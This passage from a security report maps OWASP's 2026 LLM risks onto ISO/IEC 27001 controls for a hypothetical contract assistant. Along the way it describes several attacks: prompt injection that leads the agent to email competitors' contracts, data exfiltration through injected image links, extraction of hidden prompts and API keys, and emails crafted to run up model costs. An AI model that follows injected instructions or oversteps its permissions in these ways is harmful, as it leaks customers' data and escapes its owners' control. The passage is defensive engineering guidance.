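The two database rows need different remedies. A parameterised query is enough if the model supplies only a customer number. But some tools let staff ask a question in plain English and have the model write the entire query, which leaves no fixed command for the developer to protect.

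The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises against running model-written queries directly, which would rule out many of these tools. The tutorial *LLM05* instead suggests checking that the output is a single query that only reads data, and rejecting it if it contains words such as DROP or UPDATE. It acknowledges that a determined attacker could get past these checks. Its sample code would also reject a harmless search for a contract titled "Price update 2026". A read-only database account is more dependable because the database prevents deletions, though the account must also be blocked from reading records that the person asking isn't allowed to see.

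Code that a model writes for immediate execution is even riskier. Coralogix, a monitoring company, cites Vanna.AI, a library for querying databases in plain language, which passed the model's response to a function that ran it as code. Running such code in a sandbox, isolated from the network and sensitive files, limits the damage, but the code can still be wrong.

### What the coding rules must include

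A.8.28 maps clearly onto improper output handling because developers who encode the model's output block this route of attack. UpGuard, a security company, lists output encoding among the practices the control covers.

The mapping holds only if the firm's rules cover model output. DQS, a certification body, compares several well-known secure coding guides and puts "validation of data input" first among the points they share. Developers who read this narrowly may check everything a user types but trust the model's reply, because it seems to come from their own system. *LLM05* attributes the flaw's prevalence more to this habit than to a lack of security knowledge.

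One could argue that such a firm has not really met A.8.28. According to Security Compass, the ISO guidance on secure coding includes keeping up with new threats and vulnerabilities, and improper output handling has been on OWASP's list since 2023. But an auditor who sees a coding standard, training records and code reviews might not ask about it. An explicit rule removes the doubt, for example:

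> Treat text from any model as untrusted, including a model we host ourselves. Encode or validate it for its destination immediately before use.

OWASP AI Exchange's *1. General controls* recommends treating output as untrusted if the model or its training data is untrusted. That condition is too narrow, because even a trusted, self-hosted model can repeat code from a hostile email. Output should be encoded once its destination is known, because text encoded for a web page is not safe in a shell command.

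Other frameworks already mention model output. HITRUST, which runs its own security certification scheme, requires generative AI systems to encode textual model output to protect against conventional injection attacks. It suggests that assessors test this by obtaining evidence that the system did so. P-SSCRM, a framework for software supply chain risk, includes AI models among the things that secure coding standards should suit (*P.2.2 Secure coding*). A certified firm can copy either provision into its own coding standard without waiting for ISO to revise Annex A.

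A.8.25 requires rules for secure development throughout the software life cycle, so the firm uses it to make these coding rules, reviews and tests part of every project. According to the AI Exchange, A.8.25 fully covers secure development but in little detail, since its description in ISO/IEC 27002 is one page long. OWASP SAMM, a project that helps organisations assess their software security practices, similarly describes ISO/IEC 27001 as "a mile wide and an inch deep". The firm can take the missing detail from OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, which has specific requirements for validation and encoding.

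The AI Exchange also warns that AI engineering may fall outside a firm's secure development practices. The code that connects the contract assistant to its tools might have started as a data scientist's experiment that no one reviewed. If the firm doesn't apply A.8.25 to that code, its coding standard won't protect the assistant.

The link to A.8.18 in The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping* remains forced for the contract assistant.

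### Testing the application instead of the model

Advisera's *ISO 27001 Annex A Control 8.29* describes the purpose of A.8.29 as verifying that developers have implemented the security requirements as specified. If the specification doesn't mention model output, an application that handles it improperly can still pass every test.

ISMS.online lists code reviews, vulnerability scans and penetration tests as ways to carry out the control. A reviewer can search the code for everywhere another program uses the model's output. A penetration tester may try to make the model produce harmful output, but a refusal can give a false pass, because the page might have run the harmful code if the model had produced it. tianpan.co (2026) argues for testing the whole system, because it is acceptable for a model to write harmful code if the application strips it out, but risky to rely on the model's refusal.

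Developers can do this by replacing the model with a small program that always returns the same test strings. The `<b>` sentence is a good first string to test. If "one month" appears in bold, the page isn't encoding its text. This test is inexpensive, gives the same result every time and doesn't depend on which model the firm rents.

Testing with only a script tag would give false reassurance. In *LLM05*'s main example, an attacker gets a support chatbot to repeat a script tag, which the application adds to a page using the browser function `innerHTML`. Browsers do not run script tags added this way, but they do run code attached to an image that fails to load, which is the tutorial's first test case.

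Testers should also check where the output goes after it is first displayed. AppSec Labs, a security testing company, traces it into tickets, records, notifications and logs, and checks whether another program later displays it without encoding. For example, the assistant's draft might be safe on the review page but run as code six months later, when an administrator opens it in an old case management system.

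According to tianpan.co, security teams tend to examine what goes into the model and AI teams examine the model itself, while the teams that display its output or run its tools are left out of the discussion. The firm should therefore assign each output destination to a named team and include it in the test plan.

These controls apply to software that the firm develops or can change. As with the Copilot flaw, a customer can't add encoding to a supplier's product, but it can require it in the purchase contract and test the product before accepting it.

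### Terminals and links that load themselves

The 2026 edition extends the risk to two more destinations. One is the terminal, the text window where developers run commands and, increasingly, coding assistants. A terminal treats certain character sequences, usually beginning with an invisible "escape" character, as commands to change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* reports that many language models can output this character.

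MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue, warns that attackers can use escape sequences to create fake prompts and, in some terminals, run code. The flaw can also occur in software without a language model. In October 2026 GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed a case in which Hex, a package manager for the Elixir and Erlang programming languages, printed text from package servers without neutralising control characters.

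A.8.28 covers this route, but HTML encoding doesn't fix it because replacing angle brackets leaves the escape character untouched. A program that prints model output has to remove control characters or replace them with visible text before adding any colours of its own. In the test under A.8.29, the stand-in model returns a sequence that would turn text red, and the tester checks that the text stays its normal colour.

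The terminal itself may also have a flaw. Pelaseyed (2026), in *When Terminal Output Owns Your Clipboard*, found that some versions of the Warp terminal let any program that wrote to the screen read or replace the user's clipboard without asking. An attacker could have stolen a copied password this way. A firm that writes its own assistant can filter the output, but it must rely on the vendor to update tools it buys. Those updates fall under A.8.8 on technical vulnerabilities.

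The other new destination is a client that automatically fetches links in the model's output. Suppose the page for reviewing drafts displays images, and an injected instruction makes the model write an image link to the attacker's server with a confidential clause appended to the address. When an employee opens the draft, the browser requests the image, which sends the clause to the attacker without the employee clicking anything or any script running.

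OWASP AI Exchange's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* notes that this use of an image link is not injection by the classic definition, but includes it because the web request in effect executes the data. Encoding the whole output would stop it by turning the link into plain text. But many applications convert the model's formatting into HTML so that users see headings, tables and links. The image link is valid formatting, so it still works after the conversion.

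The coding rules must therefore restrict where links lead as well as how the application encodes text. The simplest rule is to remove images from model output. If the application needs images, it can allow them only from approved hosts and enforce the same limit with a content security policy. For links that need a click, the application can remove unapproved addresses or show them in full. The firm has to clean emails before sending them because it doesn't control the recipient's mail program. Testers should check for outgoing requests as well as inspect the page, because the page may look normal.

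With these additions, A.8.28 still maps clearly to both new routes in software the firm writes. A coding standard that only requires encoding output for HTML would cover neither.

Respan reports that the 2026 entry also covers insecure code that AI assistants generate in large volumes. A.8.28 and A.8.29 apply to this code as they do to human-written code, but the firm may need more automated checks because its reviewers can't read it all.

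### Why the risk fell to tenth place

Improper output handling fell from fifth in 2025 to tenth in 2026, the largest drop on the list, even though its scope grew. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that it fell "because everything above it got more urgent, not because output handling got safe". Invicti gives the same explanation.

This accounts for only part of the drop. Excessive agency, unbounded consumption and misinformation all rose past it, which alone would have put it eighth. It also finished below hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses, although each of these slipped one place. It must have ranked lower relative to those two in the vote, the incident data or both. A plausible reason is that practitioners think the problem has a known solution. Its incidents may also be counted under other entries, since a leak through an image link usually starts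 with prompt injection and ends in the disclosure of sensitive information.

Neither reason makes an unprotected application safer. Improper output handling is one of the cheapest risks to treat, and a firm whose assistant displays formatted text or runs commands may reasonably rate it above several that OWASP ranks higher.

### Valid output that does harm

Encoding stops another program from running text that it should only display, but has no effect on output that the program is supposed to act on. For the contract assistant's email tool, a schema check confirms only that each field of a request is present and has the right type, so a well-formed request to send competitors' contracts to a customer would pass.

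The earlier rule that every attachment must belong to the recipient would block that request, but no such rule can be used to reliably check what the message says. Suppose the assistant falsely writes that the firm agrees to a two-year extension. The sentence contains no code and fits the schema, so only someone who knows the negotiations can tell that it is false.

OWASP's 2025 entry includes a borderline case in which a chatbot passes its response directly to an extension with administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. Validation would help if the response were malformed or contained a command the chatbot never needs. If the chatbot were permitted to issue the shutdown command, the developers would have to remove that permission.

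Respan similarly says that in the 2026 edition, LLM10:2026 covers unsafe use of output, while misinformation (LLM07:2026) covers wrong output, including wrong answers that drive actions. The firm can therefore record A.8.28 as a clear match for LLM10:2026, but should not cite it as protection against a bad decision by the assistant. For example, if a reply contains a fraudster's bank details, correct encoding will still deliver them to the customer unchanged.

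## Which controls address disclosure of data and hidden context?

An application that encodes its output correctly can still disclose one customer's prices to another. If the leak starts with a search that returns the wrong documents, Annex A control A.8.3, on restricting access to information, is a good defence because ordinary code can check permissions before any text reaches the model. The controls on deletion and masking are much weaker once a model has learned the information.

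Three OWASP entries cover leaks. The broadest is sensitive information disclosure (LLM02:2026), which Infosecurity Magazine describes as exposing confidential, regulated or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. The practitioners' vote and the incident record give closely similar measures of its seriousness, but not of prompt injection's. Hidden context exposure (LLM08:2026) concerns material developers put in the context window but don't intend users to see. Vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09:2026) concern the index an application searches, which an attacker can read as well as poison.

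| How information gets out | Example | OWASP risk | Main controls to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff paste it into a prompt | An employee gives a draft contract to a public chatbot | LLM02:2026 | A.5.10, A.5.14, A.8.12 |
| A search ignores permissions | A trainee's question brings up a director's employment contract | LLM02:2026, LLM09:2026 | A.8.3 |
| One tenant infers another's documents | A client works out that a rival is bidding for a project | LLM09:2026 | A.8.3 |
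| Someone copies the stored embeddings | A thief takes a backup of the index | LLM09:2026 | A.5.12, A.5.13, A.5.14 |
| The model repeats training data | A model fine-tuned on old replies quotes a customer's price | LLM02:2026 | A.5.34, A.8.10, A.8.11 |
| Someone coaxes out hidden context | A reply includes a password from the system prompt | LLM08:2026 | A.5.17 |

### What staff paste into prompts

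SC Media describes an early case in which Samsung employees gave an LLM sensitive source code while fixing a bug and used an LLM to transcribe a confidential meeting. The employees were trying to do their jobs, and no attacker was involved.

A.5.10 requires the organisation to set and implement rules for the acceptable use of information. The OWASP AI Exchange lists it among the three ISO/IEC 27002 controls most relevant to a security programme that includes AI. The control maps partially to pasting if the rules specify which information may go into which AI tool. A general rule such as "Use AI responsibly" would not have helped the employee with the bug. That employee needed specific rules and an approved tool, since people with a deadline will otherwise be tempted to use whichever tool works.

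A.5.14 requires rules, procedures or agreements for transferring information, and sending a prompt to a supplier is a transfer. When an employee asks the contract assistant a ten-word question, the assistant may send the supplier several pages of retrieved contracts along with it.

Encryption protects those pages only in transit. The OWASP AI Exchange points out that the model has to process its input unencrypted, that some suppliers log and monitor it unless the customer opts out, and that a court may order a supplier to hand over what it has stored. The model may also pass the data to other services it calls. The firm's transfer rules should therefore cover retention and onward transfers as well as encryption. The mapping is partial, because good rules reduce what a supplier holds but can't stop an employee from pasting the wrong file into an approved tool.

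A.8.12 calls for measures to prevent data leakage on systems, networks and devices that handle sensitive information. The firm could scan outgoing prompts and incoming answers. Scanners are good at finding data with a fixed format, such as card numbers, but less good at finding a confidential price in a sentence like "they're paying us about a fifth less than last year".

False alarms limit how aggressively a firm can scan. Suppose 10 of the assistant's 10,000 monthly replies leak something, and a scanner catches 90% of leaks but also flags 2% of harmless replies. The scanner will raise about 209 alerts, of which nine are real. If the firm holds every flagged reply for approval, staff will soon approve them without reading them. OWASP's *2. Input threats* adds that attackers can disguise output, for example by having the model encode a password so that it no longer looks like one. A.8.12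 is therefore a partial mapping, strongest for data with a recognisable format.

### Permission checks at retrieval

The firm's file server has permissions on each folder. To build the index, a program has to read every contract, so the firm gives it an account that can open everything. Unless someone has planned for this, the program copies the text into the index without the permissions. A trainee who can't open the directors' folder can then ask the assistant what the directors earn.

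A system prompt instruction to keep directors' pay private can't replace those permissions. An injection can bypass it, and OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* warns that the model may not follow it anyway. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* describes the core problem as the model's inability to distinguish public data from confidential information it has processed. Permissions therefore have to be checked before the text enters the context window.

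The firm can do this in three steps:

1. When the program indexes a passage, it stores the document's permissions with it.
2. When someone asks a question, the application establishes who they are from their login and not from anything they type.
3. The search considers only the passages that this person may read.

If the firm does this, A.8.3 maps clearly to the trainee's question. The model can't reveal a salary it never received, however the trainee words the request. The firm also has to update the stored permissions when they change on the file server. Otherwise, an employee who moves out of the contracts department on Monday may still be able to search its files on Friday.

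The OWASP AI Exchange advises assuming that anything retrieved can leak into the output, and retrieving only data that everyone who can see that output may access. A reply to a customer should therefore draw only on that customer's contracts, even if the employee who requested it may read every customer's contracts. A summary that the assistant posts to a channel with 40 members should use only documents that all 40 may open.

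Relying on permission checks also makes old mistakes in those permissions more serious. If someone accidentally gave the whole company access to a folder of redundancy plans, perhaps nobody noticed because nobody looked there. The assistant searches every folder for each query, so it shows the plans to anyone who asks about staffing, and this complies with A.8.3 as configured. The firm should therefore review broad permissions before it connects an index.

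#### Tenants who share an index

A tenant is a customer of a service that keeps several customers' data on shared systems. SC Media describes a case in which one tenant's proprietary information appeared in answers to another tenant's queries. It reports that specialists recommend vector stores that enforce permissions and keep datasets strictly separate.

SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* notes that an attacker may be able to infer things about other customers' documents even where authentication is in place.

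Suppose the firm sells its assistant as a service, and two rival builders keep their contracts in one index. The search finds the five closest passages in the whole index and then removes any that belong to the other builder. Most queries return several passages. But when one builder searches for "Harbour Road tender", it gets none, which suggests that all five passages belonged to its rival. The builder can infer that its rival is probably bidding for Harbour Road, even though it never saw any of the rival's documents.

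The firm could argue that it met A.8.3, since each builder read only its own files. The mapping to A.8.3 therefore covers inference only partially, unless the access policy also requires the search to exclude other tenants' passages before ranking. Separate indexes are safer still, because a shared index may reveal information through response times or relevance scores.

### Why an embedding may need the same classification as its text

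The embedding that the indexing program stores for each passage is often a list of a thousand or more numbers. The list (also called a vector) gives the passage a position in a space with that many dimensions. The program embeds each question in the same way and looks for passages that lie in a similar direction. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the overall size of the numbers in each list. With only two numbers per list, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a clause at (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.96. The same question and a clause at (−0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0, so the search returns the first clause.

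An embedding is useful only because it preserves the meaning of its source text, so it is less safe to expose than a hash, which is designed to reveal nothing about that meaning. People may assume the two are equally safe because an embedding is a list of numbers that looks like scrambled text. An attacker with a stolen embedding can guess the text, embed the guess, compare the result with the stolen embedding and revise the guess. Recovering text this way is called embedding inversion.

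According to the OWASP AI Exchange, reported attacks on embeddings range from recovering about 50–70% of the words in a sentence to reconstructing 92% of short inputs exactly. It cites *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) and *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The later attack needs no model trained for the particular embedding system, so it is easier to carry out. Adding noise to the stored vectors reduces recovery, but it also makes searches worse and doesn't fully prevent inversion.

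These figures are for sentences and short inputs. An index of contracts usually holds longer passages, so an attacker might recover less from each, but the recovered words could still include the customer's name and the price. Many applications also store the original passage next to its vector so that the program can pass it to the model. Anyone who copies such an index can read the text without inverting the vectors.

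A.5.12 and A.5.13, on classification and labelling, therefore apply to the index as well as to the contracts. Elevate Consult's *AI Data Protection in 2026* says anything derived from a confidential document must inherit its label, but that in practice records rarely link embeddings to their sources. The firm should classify the index and its backups at the level of the most sensitive document in the index. Sending vectors to an outside service counts as a transfer of the underlying text under A.5.14.

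In NIST's terms, classification comes first, like the asset inventory, because someone has to decide which data needs encryption and access rules. It doesn't prevent disclosure by itself. Classification also affects what the firm does after a theft, when staff may rate an incident as minor because "only the embeddings leaked". The AI Exchange says that if an attacker can invert the embeddings, the firm should treat the source text as exposed. That can change the decision about notifying the regulator under Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An ISMS that follows A.5.34, on privacy and personal data, needs the AI Exchange's rule in its incident procedure.

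### Deleting what a model has learned

A.8.10 requires the organisation to delete stored information that it no longer needs. For an index, this mostly means keeping track of what was derived from each document. SecureFlag's *Understanding GenAI Data Security Risks* (2026) warns that embeddings and summaries can outlive their source, so a search may still find a deleted customer record through an embedding that nobody reported for erasure. If each passage carries its document's identifier, the organisation can delete the document, its passages and its vectors together, but it also has to find any summaries and saved notes. A.8.10 then maps clearly to this disclosure route, except for copies in old backups, which remain until the organisation overwrites them.

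Deletion works differently for a trained model. Suppose the firm fine-tunes a model on 2,000 past replies, one of which says that a customer pays £41,500 a year. No single parameter holds the price, so the firm cannot locate it in the model and erase it. Yet the model may produce the figure when someone asks about that customer. Deleting the original email, the training file and every backup does not change the model. For this route, A.8.10 is a forced mapping if the firm counts only files and databases as stored information.

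One could read the control more strictly. If the price is in the parameters in some form, the system still stores it, and the firm has not complied until it removes the model or retrains it without that reply. This reading is defensible and gives better protection, but it means any deletion request could require retraining. A firm that adopts it needs a record of which documents went into which training run, and Elevate Consult notes that organisations often lack one.

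OWASP says that once training data is in a model, nobody can enforce the original differences in access rights. A trainee and a director who use the same fine-tuned model query the same parameters. A retrieval store is therefore a better place for confidential facts, because the firm can filter results by reader and delete entries. Fine-tuning is better suited to teaching tone and format, with confidential details removed from the examples.

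#### How likely a model is to repeat its training data

OWASP describes three ways training data can leak. The model may repeat it. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs training data by repeatedly adjusting the input and observing how confident the model is. In membership inference, the attacker uses the same signals to work out whether a particular person or record was in the training set. That can be harmful even if no text leaks, for example if everyone in the set was in a dispute with the firm.

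OWASP gives no rate for any of these, and a rate from one model would be a poor guide to another. It explains that the risk rises when a model overfits, storing details of individual examples instead of general patterns, and that larger models are generally more capable of storing such details.

The firm can measure how often a model it fine-tunes repeats training data. It could add 20 invented facts to the training examples, such as the price paid by a customer that doesn't exist, and then prompt the model to reproduce them. Five reproduced facts would mean the firm has a serious problem. If the model reproduces none, the true rate under those test questions could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The firm can also compare the model's answers with an index of its training data to catch long copied strings, though OWASP warns that this misses short or paraphrased ones.

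A firm that rents its model can do neither for the supplier's training data. Its main protection is the supplier's commitment not to train on the firm's prompts.

### Data-limiting measures and their ISO/IEC counterparts

The AI Exchange recommends several measures that limit how much sensitive data an AI system holds or reveals. It marks five of them, three under general controls and two under input threats, as "Not covered yet in ISO/IEC standards". For some of them, that label seems to understate the standards' coverage, since ISO and IEC added A.8.10, A.8.11 and A.8.12 to Annex A in 2022.

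| AI Exchange measure | What it involves | Closest Annex A control | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short retain | Remove or anonymise data that is no longer needed | A.8.10 | Very well for files and indexes, poorly for trained models |
| Obfuscate training data | Mask data, replace it with tokens or add noise | A.8.11 | Well for masking and tokens, poorly for noise added in training |
| Sensitive output handling | Detect and block confidential data in answers | A.8.12 | Well, if the firm applies the control to model output |
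| Data minimise | Leave out fields and records the application doesn't need | A.5.34 | Only where privacy law or a contract requires it |
| Small model | Use a model too small to store individual records | None | No match |

"Short retain" and A.8.10 give nearly the same instruction. The AI Exchange may mean that no ISO/IEC standard explains how to apply that instruction to AI. But it lists A.8.15 and A.8.16 as fully covering monitoring, even though they give no details of AI attacks. By the same reasoning, A.8.10 should count as at least partly covering "short retain".

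The finding is more convincing for minimisation. Nothing in Annex A requires the firm to leave bank details out of the index just because the assistant never needs them. If the details identify a person, privacy law may require this, and A.5.34 requires the firm to comply with that law. That protection doesn't cover a company's negotiated discount. The firm would have to add its own minimisation control, which is worth doing because attackers can't extract data the application never held.

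#### Masking

A.8.11 requires masking in line with the organisation's policies, its business needs and the law. The contract assistant could replace each customer's name with a code before sending text to the supplier, and put the names back in the answer. The supplier would then see that "Customer 17" has a notice period of one month. A.8.11 is only a partial mapping, because the firm can't mask confidential facts that the model has to use, such as an expiry date it must report.

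The remaining text may also identify the customer, as in a contract to supply catering at the city's only airport. The AI Exchange says that removing personal data is often insufficient for this reason, and that anyone who stole the table of codes could undo the masking.

Differential privacy, one of the techniques under the AI Exchange's obfuscation measure, offers a mathematical limit instead. A developer adds carefully measured noise during training so that the resulting model would be almost as likely without any one record:

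P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The inequality also has to hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including a record can make a given result at most about 11% more likely, while at ε = 5 it can make that result up to about 148 times as likely. Stronger protection requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. A firm could meet A.8.11 without using differential privacy, so an auditor who sees "masking" in the Statement of Applicability should ask which technique the firm uses.

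### Hidden context and credentials

Invicti reports that the 2026 entry covers any hidden operational context, not just the system prompt. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* lists the system prompt, developer instructions, retrieved policy text, and the names and parameters of the tools the model can call. An attacker may ask the model to repeat these, or piece them together from its answers.

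OWASP advises developers to assume that people can discover hidden context, and to keep credentials, tokens and other secrets out of it. SC Media adds that hidden context should never be the only control enforcing authorisation. The model can copy from any part of its context window, including the system prompt. A filter can stop an exact copy, but the attacker can ask for a translation or summary instead.

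The damage from a leak depends on what the developers put in the hidden context. In one of SecureFlag's examples, a system prompt or tool definition contains an API key, a kind of password that one program uses to connect to another. The attacker takes the key and uses the outside service directly, bypassing the assistant's restrictions.

A.5.17 requires a managed process for allocating and handling authentication information, and it maps clearly to this example if the process covers keys as well as staff passwords. The code that carries out the model's search requests can fetch the key from a protected store and add it to the connection, so the key never enters the context window and no prompt can extract it. If the firm finds a key in an existing prompt, it should replace the key as well as delete it from the prompt, because someone may already have copied it. It should also check tool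 descriptions and old versions of the prompt for keys.

In another of SecureFlag's examples, a support chatbot's prompt contains no password, but it includes a rule that users with a certain tier code go to a premium agent. An attacker who learns the code can pose as a premium customer. The application should look up the customer's tier from their login instead of relying on the code staying secret, so that knowing the code gains an attacker nothing. This check belongs under A.8.3.

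An attacker may also extract only the tool descriptions, which give no access but make the next injection easier to write. None of these controls prevents that, but the firm can limit what the attacker learns by giving the model only the tools each task needs and leaving notes about roles and permissions out of the tool descriptions.

Sources disagree on whether the prompt is confidential. *Sensitive information disclosed in output* calls it potentially very valuable intellectual property, whereas SecureFlag says system prompts are not meant to be secret. A firm may well have paid a lot for a good prompt and want to keep it from competitors. But if it records disclosure of the prompt as a confidentiality risk, it will struggle to find a control that reliably treats that risk, and the risk owner will probably have to accept most of it.

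Business rules in a prompt deserve more protection than its clever wording. Suppose the contract assistant's prompt says that it may offer a 15% discount to any customer who threatens to leave. A customer who gets the assistant to reveal this rule can threaten to leave just to get the discount. The firm can classify the rule under A.5.12 as confidential from customers and move it into ordinary code, which decides whether a discount applies and sends the model only the offer that this customer may see.

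## Which controls address excessive agency, runaway consumption and misinformation?

Annex A's access controls work well for an agent's permissions, as long as the firm manages the agent as its own identity. No control covers when a person must approve the agent's actions or requires a limit on what one request can cost. People still disagree about whether misinformation risk belongs in an ISMS.

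### Functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency, now LLM03:2026, as a weakness that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output cause damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong. An injection or an ordinary model mistake can trigger it. OWASP traces the weakness to three causes.

An agent has too many functions if its tools can do things its job doesn't require. Suppose the developer of the contract assistant installed a ready-made mail plugin that can read, send and delete messages. Nobody meant the assistant to delete mail, but the model can now call the plugin's delete function. OWASP also warns about plugins that developers try out, replace and forget to remove.

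An agent has too many permissions if a tool's account can do more than the tool needs. For example, the assistant's search tool only needs to read contracts, but its database account might also be able to change them. An agent has too much autonomy if it can take a serious action without anyone checking it.

In OWASP's example, a malicious email makes a mailbox assistant forward private messages to an attacker. The developer could prevent this with a plugin that only reads mail, a login with read-only access, or a rule that the user must press "send". The contract assistant's job includes answering customers, so the firm has to consider the "send" rule more closely.

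| Cause | Remedy | Closest Annex A control | Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many functions | Remove tools and functions that the job doesn't need | A.8.9 (configuration) | Partial, if the approved configuration lists every function and the firm removes the rest |
| Too many permissions | Give the agent its own identity and minimal rights | A.5.15, A.5.16, A.5.18, A.8.2 | Clear, if other systems enforce the rights |
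| Too much autonomy | Have a person approve serious actions | A.5.3 (segregation of duties) | Forced, unless the firm's rules cover the agent's actions |

### Treating an agent as an identity

The quickest way to connect an assistant is to let it use an employee's login. But if the assistant uses Maria's account, the mail log will list her as the sender of an email she never saw. When she leaves, the firm must either close her account, which breaks the assistant, or keep a former employee's account open.

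A.5.16 requires the firm to manage identities throughout their life cycle. The guidance in ISO/IEC 27002 includes non-human identities, so the control covers agents as written. OWASP recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify, short-lived credentials, and a register entry that names its human owner.

The firm can apply the related controls in the same way:

- Under A.5.15 (access control), it sets a rule that an agent has no access unless someone grants it.
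- Under A.5.18 (access rights), it reviews the assistant's rights as often as it reviews an administrator's, and removes those it no longer needs.
- Under A.8.2 (privileged access rights), it restricts the assistant's most dangerous permissions.
- Under A.5.3, it prevents the assistant from approving its own emails or changing its own limits.

OWASP judges that A.8.2 fully covers the principle of least privilege, but adds that firms must consider the risk of unwanted behaviour when they assign an agent's privileges. A firm should therefore treat sending email, which is routine for an employee, as a privileged right for an agent that reads text from strangers.

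Having its own identity shouldn't give the assistant broad rights of its own. The safest rule is to allow only what three sets of rights have in common:

allowed actions = agent's rights ∩ user's rights ∩ what the task needs

Suppose the assistant may read any contract and send mail, while Maria may read and delete the contracts of northern customers. She asks it to reply to one northern customer. The assistant may then read that customer's contracts and send the reply. It can't delete them, although Maria can, and it can't open southern contracts, although it could open them for someone else. OWASP warns that a firm's existing identity system may not support permissions this narrow or temporary, so they may require extra software.

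With these limits in place, the access controls map clearly to excessive permissions. An agent can't use a right it doesn't have, whatever the model outputs. The database and mail system must enforce the limits, because the model may not follow a limit that exists only in the system prompt.

### Why an injected agent passes every access check

"Authentication confirms identity, not intent", OWASP notes in its AI Exchange. Suppose the firm has managed the assistant's identity and rights carefully but hasn't limited them to the task. Maria looks after the customer who sent the hidden line, and also the customer's three competitors. She asks the assistant to answer the email, and the model requests the competitors' contracts. The firm's systems check four things:

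1. Is this the contract assistant? Yes, its credential is valid.
2. Is it working for an employee who has logged in? Yes, for Maria.
3. May both Maria and the assistant read these contracts? Yes.
4. May the assistant send email to this customer? Yes, that is its job.

The contracts leave the firm. Every answer was correct, and the access logs contain no failed login or refused request.

OWASP judges that A.5.3, A.5.15, A.5.16, A.5.18 and A.8.3 fully cover the AI Exchange's control on model access. That is fair as a comparison of controls, since the ISO controls and the AI Exchange's both let only approved, identifiable users reach the model. But the hidden line works through an approved user and an approved agent, so the firm would record protection it doesn't have if it copied "covers fully" into its risk register beside excessive agency.

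The research organisation RAND lists restricting a model's interface to authorised users as a measure against excessive agency (LLM08 in the 2023 edition). The measure helps if strangers could otherwise log in and direct the agent themselves. The mapping fits the hidden line poorly, because that attacker never logs in.

Limiting the assistant's rights to the task would change the third answer to no. Even then, the assistant could promise this customer an extension that nobody agreed to, because authorisation, as OWASP points out, defines what is permitted and not what is wise. An attacker might also reach a forbidden result through a series of small, permitted steps. OWASP therefore recommends limits, such as a maximum number of attachments, on the whole session as well as on each request.

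### When a person must approve

A.5.3 is the closest control to human approval because it keeps one person from controlling both halves of a sensitive task, such as entering a payment and releasing it. But a firm can separate its employees' duties and still let the assistant send anything without approval. OWASP judges that ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, covers human oversight but not the automated rules that can also check an agent's actions. It finds no further coverage in ISO/IEC standards. A firm that has only ISO/IEC 27001 needs to add its own control for human approval.

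OWASP suggests sorting an agent's actions into four tiers before deployment. The last column shows how the firm might apply them.

| Tier | What happens | In the contract assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | The agent acts alone | Searching the sender's contracts |
| Soft confirmation | The user gets a notice and can cancel | Acknowledging an email |
| Hard confirmation | A person sees the context and actively approves | Sending contract terms or an attachment |
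| Human initiation | The agent can't start until a person tells it to | Giving notice to end a contract |

The approval step has to be in the software around the model, not in the system prompt.

OWASP describes one method called a staged commit. The assistant saves its reply as a draft, and an employee opens it in the mail program and presses "send". The employee sees the exact email and its attachments rather than the assistant's summary of them. The assistant's identity may create drafts but not send them, and it must not be able to edit a draft after the employee has reviewed it.

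Staged commits turn much of the autonomy problem into a permissions problem, which A.5.18 (access rights) and A.8.2 (privileged access rights) handle well. The firm still has to decide which actions need a person's approval, and it could work through all 93 Annex A controls without making that decision.

OWASP also says approval is weaker when reviewers are tired, lack expertise or haven't followed the task closely enough to judge it. If the assistant drafts 200 replies a day and each takes two minutes to review, review takes almost seven hours. If only the 20 replies that contain terms or attachments need approval, it takes 40 minutes and each reply gets more attention. OWASP also advises firms to look for unusually high approval rates, keep the agent's own claims of urgency off the approval screen, and test whether reviewers catch bad requests.

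Larry Maccherone of the company Lumenize doubts that more approval steps are the answer. Maccherone told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh each time it runs. In Maccherone's view, firms should instead detect failures quickly and let the system adapt, which may require giving agents more freedom to repair themselves.

This is a good argument against approving an agent once and then trusting it. It is weaker against a staged commit, because the email is already complete when the employee reads it. Fast feedback is enough for mistakes the firm can undo, such as filing a contract in the wrong folder, but it comes too late for a contract already sent to a competitor.

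### What one email can cost

Unbounded consumption (LLM06:2026) occurs when an application lets people use a model without adequate limits. Infosecurity Magazine lists disrupted service, unsustainable costs and a cloned model as possible results. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry focuses on cost asymmetry, where an attacker can trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost.

Agents are especially exposed because each call to the model usually includes all the text from earlier calls. If the first call contains c tokens and each step adds d more, then n calls contain:

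total input = n × c + d × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. Suppose c is 4,000, d is 1,000 and the supplier charges an illustrative $5 per million input tokens. The assistant answers an ordinary email in three calls. A customer then asks it by email to compare every clause with every earlier draft, and it makes 60 calls while searching.

| | Ordinary email | Expensive email |
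|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 3 | 60 |
| Input tokens | 15,000 | 2,010,000 |
| Cost of one email | $0.075 | $10.05 |
| Cost of 480 emails | $36 | $4,824 |

The expensive email needs 20 times as many calls but costs 134 times as much, and the sender pays no more to write it. Under a limit of 20 emails an hour, a customer could still send 480 of them in a day. The model's output would add to the real bill, and any discount for repeated text would reduce it.

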